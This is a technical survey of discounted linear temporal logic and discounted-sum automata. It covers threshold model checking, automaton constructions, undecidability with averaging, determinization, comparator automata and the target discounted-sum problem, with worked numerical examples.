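| p (a basic predicate) | 1 if p holds at the first position, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| X φ ("next") | the value of φ from the next position |
| φ U ψ | for each position i, take the smallest of ψ's value at i and φ's values before i; the result is the best of these over all i (strictly, the supremum) |
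| φ U_η ψ | the same, after multiplying the value at each position j by η(j) |

F_η ψ is short for True U_η ψ, and G_η ψ is short for ¬F_η ¬ψ. F_γ and G_γ denote these operators when η(i) = γ^i. They have the same values on a trace as DCTL's discounted maximum and minimum. The value of a system is the infimum of the values over all its traces.

Two traces of the server show the effect of mixing the two kinds of operator when γ = 0.9. In both, a request arrives at step 0 and every 50 steps after that. On the first trace, every answer takes 2 steps. On the second, every answer takes 1 step except the answer to the request at step 1,000, which takes 20.

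| Formula | Always 2 steps | 1 step, but once 20 |
|---|---|---|
| G (waiting → F answering) | 1 | 1 |
| G (waiting → F_γ answering) | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| G_γ (waiting → F_γ answering) | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, F_γ measures each delay from when the request arrives, and the ordinary G takes the value of the worst request in the run. The slow answer at step 1,000 counts as much as it would at step 0. In the last row, G_γ also discounts by the age of the system, so the slow answer has almost no effect and the ranking of the two traces reverses. An engineer who wants a server to respond quickly throughout its life needs the middle formula. DCTL, whose temporal operators are all discounted, has no direct equivalent.

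Like DCTL's F and G, these operators do not sum values across steps. The value of F_γ p is the largest discounted value of p at any single step, so with γ = 0.9 it is 0.729 whether p holds only at step 3 or at every step from 3 onwards.

Almagor and colleagues illustrate the logic with a disk whose bits flip at random and a repair procedure that introduces errors at first and removes more of them the longer it runs. Their formula is G F_η (init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate), where init and terminate mark the start and end of a repair. Its value is higher when repairs are long and the gaps between them are short. Suppose η(i) = 0.99^i, μ(i) = 0.9^i, and a repair starts every 50 steps and lasts 20. The worst position is just after a start, 49 steps before the next, and the value there is 0.99^49 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 0.54. If one repair stops after only 2 steps, the value drops to 0.32. It would be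 the same if that repair had never happened, because F_η takes its value from the next good repair instead of the short one. The formula's value therefore reflects the lack of a good repair but not the extra errors that the short one caused.

### A threshold turns a discount into a deadline

Suppose F_γ p must have a value of at least 0.5, with γ = 0.9. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the requirement holds exactly when p occurs within six steps. In general, γ^i is at least v when i is at most log v / log γ. The table gives the latest step at which p can first occur for F_η p to meet the threshold.

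| Threshold | η(i) = 0.9^i | η(i) = 0.99^i | η(i) = 1/(i + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 68 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 229 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 458 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 65 | 687 | 999 |

Asking a yes-or-no question about the value therefore brings back the abrupt cutoff that discounting was meant to remove. For a single "eventually", the discounted formula with a threshold is equivalent to an LTL formula with a deadline, p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ …)). The discounted formula adds a ranking of all the traces, from which the engineer can choose a deadline later. The threshold matters as much as γ does. At γ = 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 extends the deadline from 6 steps to 43.

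The last column shows why Almagor and colleagues allow functions other than γ^i. With 1/(i + 1), the first step of delay halves the value, but an event 999 steps away still has weight 0.001. No single γ discounts short delays this heavily and long ones this lightly. With such functions, however, the ranking of two future events can change as time passes (time inconsistency).

Nesting produces requirements that are harder to write as separate deadlines. F_γ (a ∧ F_γ b) has value γ^(i+j) if a first occurs at step i and b occurs j steps later, provided no later a gives a higher value. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the two waits can total at most six steps. If the outer factor is 0.9 and the inner one 0.99, one step spent waiting for a lowers the value as much as about ten steps spent waiting for b.

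Negation makes one deadline depend on another. An example is F_γ (a ∧ G_γ ¬b), again with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, on a trace where a occurs once. If a occurs at step i and b first follows it j steps later, the value is 0.9^i × (1 − 0.9^j). The later a occurs, the longer b must be absent afterwards for the value to reach the threshold. The minimum j is 7 when a occurs at step 0, 11 at step 3 and 27 at step 6.

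### From formula to automaton

Classical LTL model checking translates a formula into an automaton and searches the product of the automaton and the system for a trace that violates the formula. Almagor and colleagues use the same method for discounted LTL, even though a discounted formula can take infinitely many values and so would seem to need an automaton with infinitely many states.

The first step builds an alternating automaton from the formula and the threshold. Each state is an assertion about the rest of the trace, such as F_γ p > 0.5. On reading the next position, the automaton replaces the assertion with a combination of new ones, joined by "or" (one must hold) or "and" (all must hold). For example, F_γ p > t is true if p holds now; otherwise the rest of the trace must satisfy F_γ p > t/γ, because each step of delay multiplies the value by γ.

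With γ = 0.9, the thresholds in successive states are 0.5, 0.556, 0.617, 0.686, 0.762, 0.847 and 0.941. The next would be 1.045, which no value can exceed, so the automaton rejects. The seven states correspond to steps 0 to 6, which gives the same deadline as before. Nakagawa and Hasuo call this cutoff the event horizon in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014). It depends on the threshold, unlike the effective horizon, which depends only on γ and is 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

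Three further details make the construction work for every formula:

- For a function such as 1/(i + 1), dividing the threshold by a constant is not enough, and the state has to record how many steps have already passed. Exponential weights need no such record, since γ^(i+k) is just γ^k times γ^i.
- If the threshold is 0 there is no cutoff, because F_η p > 0 holds however late p comes. The construction then replaces the discounted operators with ordinary ones and continues with a classical LTL formula.
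- A negation turns φ > t into an assertion that a smaller formula is below 1 − t. Each such change moves to a subformula, so it can happen only finitely often, and between changes the cutoff leaves finitely many states.

The automaton is also "weak", which here means that its only cycles are loops from a state to itself. Every branch of a run therefore either ends or eventually stays in one state forever. Staying is accepted if the state requires that an ordinary until never reach its threshold, and rejected if the state requires something to happen eventually.

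The second step turns the alternating automaton into an ordinary Büchi automaton, which follows one state at a time, so each state must represent a set of assertions. In general, an alternating automaton with n states can give 2^n sets, but most are redundant here. Anything that satisfies F_γ p > 0.7 also satisfies F_γ p > 0.5, so only the first assertion needs to be kept. For a formula of length m, this leaves n^m sets, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

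In the third step, the algorithm combines the Büchi automaton with the system. To check that every trace has a value of at least v, it builds the automaton for ¬φ > 1 − v, which accepts the counterexamples. If the server's requirement is that G (waiting → F_γ answering) have a value of at least 0.5, a counterexample is a trace with a waiting step and no answer within the next six steps. The server as described has many counterexamples because it can wait forever or crash. If the designer rules out crashes and adds a timer that forces an answer within six steps of each request, the algorithm finds no counterexample, so the server meets the requirement.

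Repeating the check with different thresholds gives the value to any desired precision. Each check halves the interval in which the value can lie, so ten checks locate it to within 0.001.

### Traces that never repeat

The automaton is exact only for lassos, which are traces that consist of a finite start followed by a loop repeated forever. On other traces, the discounted formula G F_η p can have the value 0 even though the ordinary formula G F p holds. This happens when p keeps recurring but the gaps between occurrences are 1, 2, 3, 4 steps and so on, because the gaps grow without limit and the worst weight tends to 0.

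The assertion G F_η p > 0 therefore means that some fixed bound limits all the gaps between occurrences of p. Almagor and colleagues point out that this property is not omega-regular, so no finite automaton can recognise it exactly. Their construction replaces it with G F p and wrongly accepts the trace with growing gaps. The two formulas have the same truth value on a lasso, because a loop that contains p repeats it at regular intervals.

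Model checking remains correct despite this defect. A finite automaton that accepts at least one trace also accepts a lasso. So if the combined automaton accepts anything, it accepts a lasso, and because the construction is exact on lassos, that lasso is a genuine counterexample. The defect also does not arise when the formula has a positive threshold. For example, G F_γ p ≥ 0.5 at γ = 0.9 requires p within six steps of every position, which a finite automaton can check.

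### What it costs

For exponential discounting with rational γ and v, Almagor and colleagues prove that the threshold problem is in PSPACE, meaning it needs memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the threshold. In the size of the system, it is in NLOGSPACE, a class of problems that need very little memory. Both bounds are the same as for classical LTL. Translating the formula into the discounted mu-calculus instead gives only approximate values and can make the formula exponentially longer.

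The matching bounds do not show how strongly the size of the automaton depends on γ. A single discounted "eventually" needs about log v / log γ states. For γ close to 1, this number grows exponentially in the length of γ when written out, since each additional 9 in 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 makes γ one digit longer and the number of states about ten times larger. With v = 0.5 and γ = 0.999999, the automaton has nearly 700,000 states for this one operator. Almagor and colleagues describe the number of states as polynomial in the length of v and γ, which cannot be right for such γ. This error does not by itself undermine the PSPACE result, which allows for exponentially many states because the search can generate them as it goes. But an engineer who wants a long horizon should expect the automaton to grow in proportion to it.

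### Averages, and why they break the method

The logic combines requirements by taking the larger or smaller of their values. Engineers often want a compromise instead, such as giving equal weight to reaching φ soon and avoiding ψ for a long time. An averaging operator φ ⊕ ψ, whose value is the mean of the values of φ and ψ, would express this as F_η φ ⊕ G_η ¬ψ.

Adding this operator makes the threshold problem undecidable, for any discount function whatever. The proof uses the fact that averages can compare two lengths of time. Suppose a trace begins with i positions marked a, followed by j positions marked b. One discounted until has the value η(i) and another has η(j). Averaging each with the negation of the other and taking the smaller result gives

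1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2

which equals 1/2 exactly when i = j. With γ = 0.9, lengths 3 and 3 give 0.5, and lengths 3 and 4 give about 0.464.

That is enough to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program that can increase, decrease and test two numbers. A trace records the machine's run, with each counter written as a string of repeated marks, and a formula checks that the lengths match from one instruction to the next. The formula can reach 1/2 only on the record of a correct halting run. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts, so none can decide the threshold problem.

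The event horizon fails here because the threshold lies exactly at the critical value. For long strings, the difference between η(i) and η(j) is tiny but still determines whether the value is 1/2 or just below it, so even the distant future cannot be ignored.

Model checking for LTL with averages but no discounting stays in PSPACE, and model checking for DCTL is decidable even with both. Discounted LTL model checking also remains decidable if formulas can be multiplied by a constant. For example, in G (request → (response ∨ ∇ X response)), where ∇ multiplies by 2/3, an immediate response is worth 1, a response one step later is worth 2/3, and any later response is worth 0.

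The problem also becomes decidable if an approximate answer is enough. Given a margin ε, Nakagawa and Hasuo's method finds a trace of the system whose value is within ε of the best possible, even for formulas with averages. It covers any operator that is continuous and never decreases when its inputs increase. The margin restores the event horizon, since nothing beyond a certain point can change the value by more than ε. Their automaton has numbers on its states instead of accept or reject, and the best trace leads to the highest-numbered state that a trace can revisit forever. Applying the search to ¬φ approximates the system's worst value for φ. Their experiments suggest that averages substantially increase the running time.

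### Goals that reward delay

Nakagawa and Hasuo look for a near-optimal trace because an optimal one may not exist. Their example is the formula G_η F p, a discounted "always" around an ordinary "eventually", in a system where p can happen at most once. If p happens at step k, then F p is true up to step k and false afterwards, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 1 − 0.9^(k+1). That is 0.69 for k = 10 and 0.99998 for k = 100. Postponing p always increases the value, but the value is 0 if p never happens, so no trace is optimal.

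The fault arises because the inner F does not penalise delay and the outer G_η penalises the eventual failure less the later it comes. Replacing the inner F with F_η would penalise the delay.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a related example without discounting. An agent can move to state 0 or state 1 at every step, and its goal is to reach state 1 eventually. From state 0, both moves have value 1, because the agent can still reach state 1 after either. A policy that always picks a move with the highest value can therefore stay in state 0 forever. If the goal is instead F_γ with γ = 0.9, moving to state 1 at once is worth 0.9 and waiting one step is worth at most 0.81, so the same policy moves to state 1 at once.

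### Discounting towards a value other than 0

Under U_η, an event that never comes is worth 0, the same as a failure, which is too harsh for optional behaviour. Almagor and colleagues therefore define an operator whose value approaches a chosen number z as the delay grows. An event with value x at step i contributes η(i)·x + (1 − η(i))·z.

One example is a scheduler that may run a defragmentation tool when nothing else needs the processor. With z = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, running the tool at step 5 gives a value of about 0.80, a bonus over the neutral 0.5 for never running it. A higher z, such as 3/4, suits a system that the designer expects to improve with time.

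The automaton construction still works. If the threshold differs from z, events far enough in the future do not affect the comparison, as before. If the threshold equals z, even a very late success lifts the value slightly above it, so the construction uses the ordinary until operator. Almagor and colleagues also add operators that look into the past and discount older events. With these operators and exponential discounting, the problem remains in PSPACE.

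### Synthesis at the exact threshold

In threshold synthesis, the controller sets some of the predicates, the environment sets the rest, and every resulting trace must have a value above a threshold v. Almagor and colleagues give a partial solution. If some controller keeps every trace's value strictly above v, their procedure produces one that keeps every value at or above v. If the best controller achieves exactly v, the procedure may not find it.

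The gap comes from traces that never settle into a loop. Model checking needs only one counterexample, which can be a lasso, a trace that ends in a repeating loop. A controller must work for every input from the environment, including inputs that never start looping. On the resulting traces, the automaton may accept a value of exactly v even though the specification requires more than v. For most purposes the gap is small, since an engineer who wants 0.5 can specify a value above 0.499 and, whenever 0.5 is achievable, will get a controller that guarantees at least 0.499.

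*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes a different approach to graded synthesis, for finite traces. The designer assigns a preference value to each of several formulas, and the algorithm finds a strategy that guarantees the highest possible value. In terms of complexity class, this is no harder than ordinary synthesis. The value depends on which formulas the strategy satisfies, not on how late it satisfies them, unless a formula mentions a deadline.

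### Several agents

When several agents act at once, each may have its own goal and discount the future differently. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* adds the operator U_η to Strategy Logic, whose formulas can refer to strategies directly. A formula can state that one agent has a strategy that gives its discounted goal a high value, whatever strategies the others use.

In one of its examples, a hiring committee of Ann and Bob considers candidates a, b and c in turn and hires the first one they both vote for. Ann wants to hire b at any time, or else to hire anyone soon, with weight 1/(i + 1). Bob only wants to hire someone soon, with weight (1/2)^i.

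| Candidate hired | Step | Value for Ann | Value for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| c | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

If Ann rejects a and accepts the others while Bob accepts everyone, they hire b. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Bob would prefer a, but he cannot hire a without Ann's vote.

The paper also writes a formula for equilibrium, intended to say that if an agent could achieve its goal by switching strategy, its present strategy already achieves it. This doesn't quite work with graded values, because an implication from a value x to a value y has the value max(1 − x, y), which doesn't test whether y is at least x. Suppose Ann votes only for c, so that her value is 0.25 when she could have had 1. On the intended reading, the formula's value is 0.25 for this pair of strategies and 0.75 for the equilibrium.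 A value above 0 therefore doesn't prove equilibrium, and one has to compare the agents' values directly.

Discount functions in this logic may stay constant as long as they never increase, whereas Almagor and colleagues require a strict decrease. The weaker condition allows a function that is 1 before step n and 0 from step n on, with which F_η expresses an ordinary deadline. The paper also uses this freedom to model a negotiation in which Alice and Beth divide a pie that keeps its full size up to step 2 and shrinks to one eighth by step 3. If Beth accepts Alice's offer of a third, she gets 1/3 of the pie at step 2. If she refuses and wins two thirds at step 3, she gets only about 0.08 of the original pie, so accepting is better.

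Model checking is PSPACE-complete if strategies depend only on the current state and the discount functions are computable in polynomial space. If strategies can depend on the whole history and discounting is exponential, the time bound is a tower of k + 1 exponentials, where k is the number of times the formula alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". Both bounds match those of the same logic without discounting.

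*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) combines strategies with the long-run average instead. A group of agents must have a single strategy that enforces a temporal goal and keeps the mean payoff above given thresholds. Separate strategies for the two requirements are not enough, because there may be no single strategy that meets both.

### Sums and dense time

According to Almagor and colleagues, Eleni Mandrali's 2012 discounted LTL adds up discounted values over time, whereas their own logic takes the value at the best moment. With a sum, a server that keeps answering would score higher than one that answers once. All of Mandrali's temporal operators are discounted, so her logic cannot express an ordinary "eventually". She studies the logic's algebra but does not address model checking.

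All these logics count steps, which is a poor measure of delay when steps take different amounts of time. Fahrenberg and Larsen (2009), in *Discounting in Time*, compare two ways of discounting the costs of a run in continuous time. Discounting by step multiplies later costs by γ after every discrete event. Discounting by elapsed time gives a cost at time T the weight γ^T. Suppose a machine waits ten seconds and then incurs a cost. Nine extra housekeeping events during those ten seconds would multiply the cost's weight by γ^9 under discounting by step, but would not change its weight under discounting by elapsed time.

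Fahrenberg and Larsen then show that discounting by elapsed time is essentially the only choice with a natural additive property: the cost of two successive delays equals the cost of the first plus a weight times the cost of the second, where the weight depends only on the length of the first delay. If costs vary continuously and accrue at a constant rate during a delay, the weight must have the form γ^t, where t is the length of the first delay. The theorem is about the costs of runs, not the values of formulas, but the same property makes exponential weights convenient in the automaton for discounted LTL, which can update a threshold instead of recording the time already spent waiting.

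## Automata that compute discounted sums

Fees, energy use and lost requests add up over time, so a specification about them needs the whole discounted sum. A discounted-sum automaton computes this sum, whereas discounted LTL takes its value from the best or worst moment. The automaton is finite, with a rational weight on every transition and a fixed discount factor γ. It takes one transition for each event in the trace. The path it follows is called a run, and the value of the run is the discounted sum of the weights along that path.

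A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions for the same event, so one trace may have many runs. Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, define the value of a trace as the lowest value among its runs (strictly, the infimum). Others take the highest. Multiplying every weight by −1 turns one convention into the other.

Suppose a hosting company offers the server's owner two tariffs. The flat tariff costs 1 per step. The metered tariff costs 3 for a step with a request and nothing for an idle step. An automaton for this offer picks a tariff at the start and keeps it, so every trace has two runs, and the value of the trace is the cost of the cheaper tariff. With γ = 1/2, the flat tariff always costs a discounted total of 2. If the only request comes at step 1, the metered tariff costs 1.5, so the value is 1.5.

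### Three questions about costs

Verification asks three standard questions about such automata:

- Emptiness: does any trace have a value below a given threshold?
- Universality: does every trace have a value of at most the threshold?
- Inclusion: given two automata, is the value of every trace in one at most its value in the other?

Inclusion is easiest to picture under the highest-value convention, when the runs of one automaton give the costs an implementation can incur on a trace and the runs of the other give the costs the specification permits. Inclusion then holds exactly when the implementation never costs more than the specification allows on any trace.

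Emptiness can be decided in polynomial time by finding the infinite path with the smallest discounted sum in the automaton's graph. Universality is harder because a counterexample is a trace on which every run's discounted sum exceeds the threshold, so an algorithm has to track all the runs at once. Inclusion has the same difficulty when the specification is nondeterministic. All three problems can be solved in polynomial time for deterministic automata, which have only one run per trace. A natural approach is therefore to try to convert a nondeterministic automaton into an equivalent deterministic one.

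### The gap between two runs

For ordinary finite automata, the subset construction does this by remembering which states the runs could have reached so far. With weights, the deterministic automaton must also remember how far each run is behind the best one. A lead of 1 matters more as time passes, because the costs still to come shrink by a factor of γ at every step. Boker and Henzinger therefore measure the lead in the units of the current step. After k steps, the gap between two runs is the difference between their costs so far, divided by γ^k. If the gap is g and the next two weights differ by d, the new gap is

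g′ = (g + d)/γ

In the hosting example, let g be the metered cost minus the flat cost. A request adds 2 to the difference and an idle step subtracts 1. With γ = 1/2, future idle steps can lower g by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and future requests can raise it by at most 4. Once g is above 2, the flat tariff will be cheaper overall whatever happens next, and once g is below −4, the metered tariff will be.

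The gap starts at 0. A request takes it to 2(0 + 2) = 4, which settles which tariff is cheaper. An idle step takes it to −2. From there, a request brings it back to 0, and another idle step takes it to −6, which also settles the comparison. Four states are therefore enough for a deterministic automaton that always charges the cost of the cheaper tariff.

| State | On a request | On an idle step |
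|---|---|---|
| Gap 0 (start) | charge 1, flat has won | charge 0, gap becomes −2 |
| Gap −2 | charge 3, gap becomes 0 | charge 0, metered has won |
| Flat has won | charge 1 | charge 1 |
| Metered has won | charge 3 | charge 0 |

If idle steps and requests alternate forever, starting with an idle step, the gap alternates between −2 and 0, and both tariffs cost exactly 2.

The construction stops because doubling an integer gives another integer. More generally, if 1/γ is an integer and all the weights are multiples of 1/c, every gap is also a multiple of 1/c. Only gaps within a bounded range matter, and that range contains finitely many multiples of 1/c. Boker and Henzinger prove that an automaton with n states then has a deterministic equivalent with at most m^n states, where m is c times the largest difference between two weights. The bound for the hosting example is 3³ = 27, though four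 states suffice. For other automata, a deterministic equivalent may need exponentially many states in n. The number needed can also grow in proportion to the size of the weights, so adding a digit to a weight may multiply the number of states by ten.

The theorem requires every state to have a transition for every event. Without this requirement, other runs can get stuck, and a run too far behind to catch up may be the only one left. No run can then be discarded, however large its gap, and for every γ there is an automaton without a deterministic equivalent.

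### When 1/γ is not an integer

Now let γ be 2/3, so that each step multiplies the gap by 3/2. The outcome is undecided as long as the gap lies between −6 and 3. Alternating idle steps and requests, starting with an idle step, take the gap from 0 to −3/2, 3/4, −3/8 and 39/16. The numerator stays odd, so the denominator doubles at every step and no gap occurs twice. From any undecided gap, at least one of the two events leads to another undecided gap. Some trace therefore passes through infinitely many different undecided gaps.

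A deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each gap. A prefix with gap g can be followed by a request at every step or by no requests at all. The flat tariff is cheaper in the first case and the metered tariff in the second, and the two values differ by 3 − g in the units of the current step. An automaton that was in the same state after two prefixes would give the same difference for both, which is wrong if their gaps differ.

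Boker and Henzinger prove that for every rational γ whose inverse is not an integer, some discounted-sum automaton cannot be determinized. For rational γ, determinization is therefore guaranteed exactly when 1/γ is an integer. An integer 1/γ also guarantees that some discounted-sum automaton computes the maximum of two automata's values on each word. This can fail for other values of γ, even when both automata are deterministic.

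The theory is cleanest when 1/γ is an integer, but this holds only for γ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which give an effective horizon of at most two steps. That is far too short for a server or a flight controller. A long horizon needs a factor such as γ = 0.99, for which 1/γ is 100/99, so an engineer who wants one has to look for an approximation or a special case.

### Approximate determinization

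Every complete discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic approximation whose value is within ε of the original on every trace, for any ε > 0. The simplest method is to follow all runs to a depth where the remaining discounted weights can add up to at most ε. With γ = 0.99, weights between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that depth is 917 steps, as in the example from Shapley's games. Even with two possible events, the automaton would need to distinguish 2^917 prefixes.

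Boker and Henzinger instead keep the gap construction and round each gap to a fixed grid. Every step can add a rounding error, but discounting shrinks the later errors, so their total stays bounded. With γ = 0.99, rounding by at most 0.0001 at every step changes the total by at most 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01. The gaps that matter are no larger than 100 in size, so a grid with spacing 0.0002 has about half a million values up to that size. In general, following all the runs takes a number of states exponential in the horizon, and rounding reduces this to a number exponential in the number of digits of the horizon. The number of states is still exponential in the size of the original automaton, measured in states, and in the number of digits of precision, and they prove that no method can avoid this.

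Inclusion can therefore be checked approximately. To test whether an implementation's value ever exceeds its specification's, one approximates both automata to within ε/4, subtracts the specification from the implementation, and finds the largest difference on any trace. If it is above ε/2, the implementation exceeds the specification on some trace. Otherwise, the excess is at most ε on every trace. When the largest true excess lies between 0 and ε, the test may give either answer. Deciding exactly whether the excess is at most ε is just as hard as deciding inclusion exactly, because adding ε(1 − γ) to every weight of an automaton raises all its values by exactly ε.

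Unlike discounted-sum automata, automata that score a trace by its mean payoff do not in general have deterministic approximations. Their universality and inclusion problems are undecidable.

### Comparator automata

Checking inclusion between two automata only requires finding which of two sums is larger, so determinizing an automaton for this purpose is unnecessary. *Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification* (Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi, 2018) instead compares the sums with a separate automaton, called a comparator. The comparator is an ordinary Büchi automaton without weights. It reads two weight sequences in parallel and accepts if the discounted sum of the first is at most that of the second (or strictly smaller, or equal, depending on the version). When 1/γ is an integer, it can track the gap between the two sums with finitely many states.

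With the comparator in hand, and the value of a trace defined as the highest over its runs, inclusion takes four steps:

1. Give every transition a unique label, so that each run becomes a distinct sequence of labels.
2. Pair each run of the implementation with every run of the specification on the same trace.
3. Keep the pairs that the comparator accepts, in which the implementation's run costs no more than the specification's.
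4. Drop the specification's half of each remaining pair. This leaves the implementation runs that the specification permits, and inclusion holds if no implementation run is missing.

The last step compares two ordinary Büchi automata, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Bansal and colleagues conclude that inclusion is also PSPACE-complete for integer 1/γ. The earlier method determinized the automata and needed exponential time. When inclusion fails, the missing runs also yield a Büchi automaton that accepts every trace on which the implementation's discounted sum is too high, which is more informative to an engineer than a single counterexample.

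Bansal and colleagues also prove that a comparator exists for all pairs of bounded weight sequences only if 1/γ is an integer. When 1/γ is a non-integer fraction above 2, they construct a sequence whose sum equals a threshold, though no prefix determines the outcome. A finite automaton reading this sequence must be in the same state after two different prefixes, and they show that 1/γ would then have to solve an equation that no non-integer fraction can satisfy. For 1/γ between 1 and 2, they rely on an earlier proof.

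An automaton can also compare a single sum with a fixed number, as synthesis with comparators does to find strategies that are good enough. In *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) handle many thresholds at once with an automaton that determines which of several intervals contains the sum. Running one comparator per threshold would make the number of states exponential in the number of intervals. Their construction avoids this because the difference between the gaps to any two thresholds grows at each step. With γ = 1/2 and weights between −1 and 1, a threshold is undecided only while its gap lies between −2 and 2. The gaps to the thresholds 0.5 and 1 start 0.5 apart and are 8 apart after four steps, so from then on at most one of the two can be undecided. The automaton therefore needs to follow only one gap after a short initial phase,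 and its size grows linearly with the number of intervals.

This is useful in practice for MDPs in which the value of an outcome jumps, for instance when a cost exceeds a budget. For integer 1/γ, Bertrand and colleagues find a policy that maximises the exact probability of staying within the budget. Methods that cut the sum off after finitely many steps can misclassify traces whose sums are very close to the budget. As of August 2026, it was an open question which individual thresholds still allow a comparator when 1/γ is not an integer.

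### Different discount factors in one comparison

A provider and a customer may discount the same costs at different rates. In *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, Boker and Hefetz (2023) show that automata with different discount factors can still be compared if each uses a single factor, because one automaton's discounted costs soon become negligible relative to the other's.

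Suppose the implementation has γ = 1/2 and the specification has γ = 1/3. After k steps, the implementation's weights count (3/2)^k times as much as the specification's. Suppose also that, in the units of the current step, any departure from the implementation's highest-value continuation lowers its value by at least 0.1, and the specification's possible continuations differ in value by at most 3. Since (3/2)^9 is about 38, which is more than 3/0.1 = 30, no departure from step 9 onwards can increase the overrun. To find the largest overrun, the algorithm tries every possible beginning of nine steps. It then considers only the continuations with the highest value under the implementation and picks the one with the lowest value under the specification. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the same bounds of 0.1 and 3 would require beginnings of 336 steps.

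The method needs a deterministic specification but allows a nondeterministic implementation, and it works for any two rational factors. It runs in polynomial space if the factors are written in unary. If 1/γ is an integer for both automata, one can determinize the specification first, so comparison is decidable for any two such automata, though it may take more memory. The deterministic case is the valuable one for long horizons, because an engineer who can write the specification as a deterministic automaton gets an exact answer even at γ = 0.99. If both automata have the same factor, the check reduces to finding the best path in their product.

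Comparison becomes undecidable when each transition in an automaton can have its own discount factor, even if the inverses of all the factors are integers. Discounting normally prevents an automaton from counting, because early events outweigh later ones. Boker and Hefetz cancel this effect by giving a transition with factor γ the weight 1 − γ. The discounted weights of a sequence of such transitions then add up to 1 minus the product of their factors, regardless of their order. For the factors 1/5 and 1/4, the sum is 4/5 + (1/5)(3/4) = 0.95 in one order and 3/4 + (1/4)(4/5) = 0.95 in the other.

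If one automaton uses the factor 1/5 for each increase of a counter and 1/4 for each decrease, and another swaps the two factors, their totals are equal exactly when there are as many increases as decreases, which means the counter is back at zero. This zero test is needed to simulate a two-counter machine, which is also used to prove that discounted LTL with averages is undecidable. Comparison stays decidable for a restricted class in which the factor depends only on the part of the trace read so far, provided both automata choose their factors in the same way.

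### Hitting a target exactly

None of these results settles universality or inclusion for nondeterministic automata with an arbitrary rational γ. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, trace much of the difficulty to a question that Jean-François Raskin first raised while analysing discounted-sum automata. Given a rational discount factor γ, rational weights a and b, and a rational target t, is there an infinite sequence of a's and b's whose discounted sum is exactly t?

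An algorithm for universality would also decide whether some sequence of the two weights has a discounted sum equal to the target t. Subtracting t(1 − γ) from both weights moves the target to 0. We can then build an automaton with two runs on each sequence, one that adds up the discounted weights and one that adds up their negatives. The runs have values v and −v, and the automaton gives the sequence the lower of the two, which is negative unless v = 0. So every sequence has a value strictly below 0 exactly when none hits the target.

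The problem is also one about writing numbers. Shifting and rescaling turns the weights into 0 and 1, and the question becomes whether some number has an expansion in base 1/γ that uses only the digits 0 and 1. With γ = 2/5 the base is 5/2, and

10/21 = 2/5 + (2/5)³ + (2/5)⁵ + … = 0.101010…

One can again find such an expansion by tracking a gap, here the part of the number still to be represented, rescaled at each step. Each step multiplies the gap by 5/2. If the result is at least 1, the next digit is 1 and the new gap is the result minus 1. Otherwise, the digit is 0 and the result is the new gap. Starting from 10/21, the first step gives 25/21, so the digit is 1 and the new gap is 4/21. The second step gives 10/21, so the digit is 0 and the gap is back at its starting value, which means the digits 1, 0 repeat forever.

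For 1/2, by contrast, the gaps are 1/4, 5/8, 9/16, 13/32, 1/64 and so on, with growing denominators. At the twelfth step the gap reaches about 0.79. This exceeds 0.111… = 2/3, the largest number that the digits 0 and 1 can represent after the point, so 1/2 has no such expansion.

For γ below 1/2, at most one digit can work at each step, because a 0 followed by all 1s is worth less than a 1 followed by all 0s. The search ends only if the gap becomes too large, in which case there is no solution, or if a gap repeats, in which case the solution is eventually periodic. If a solution exists but never becomes periodic, the search runs forever. Boker, Henzinger and Otop do not know whether any rational number has such an expansion in base 5/2.

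| Case | What is known |
|---|---|
| γ at least 1/2 | a solution exists whenever t lies between the smallest and largest possible sums |
| γ = 1/n for an integer n | decidable in PSPACE |
| Sequences that eventually repeat, any rational γ | decidable in PSPACE |
| Finite sequences, any rational γ | decidable in PSPACE |
| All infinite sequences, any other γ below 1/2 | open as of September 2026 |

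The test for repeating solutions uses denominators. If the base is p/q in lowest terms, then once the numerator of a gap is not divisible by q, the denominators grow forever and no gap can recur. For 1/2 in base 5/2, the starting numerator 1 is not divisible by 2, which rules out a repeating expansion before computing any steps. Finite sequences reduce to repeating ones because they can be continued with zeros forever.

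Most of these results date from 2015. The November 2025 revision expands the original paper and corrects the statements of three theorems, including those on finite sequences and on the exact-value problem. The exact-value problem is to decide whether an automaton gives some trace exactly the value t. For finite traces, it is decidable for functional automata, in which all accepting runs on a trace have the same value. Universality and inclusion are also decidable for functional automata, as are their strict versions, which earlier work had left open.

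The first row of the table shows that the two-weight problem is trivial for every γ above 1/2, but an automaton can restrict which sequences are possible, so a long horizon does not guarantee an easy problem. Boker, Henzinger and Otop give the example of γ = 2/3 with a forced 0 at every other step, which is equivalent to a free choice at every step with γ = 4/9. Similarly, a system with γ = 0.99 that can choose its weight only once every 69 steps has an effective factor of 0.99^69, which is just below 1/2, so the problem is difficult again.

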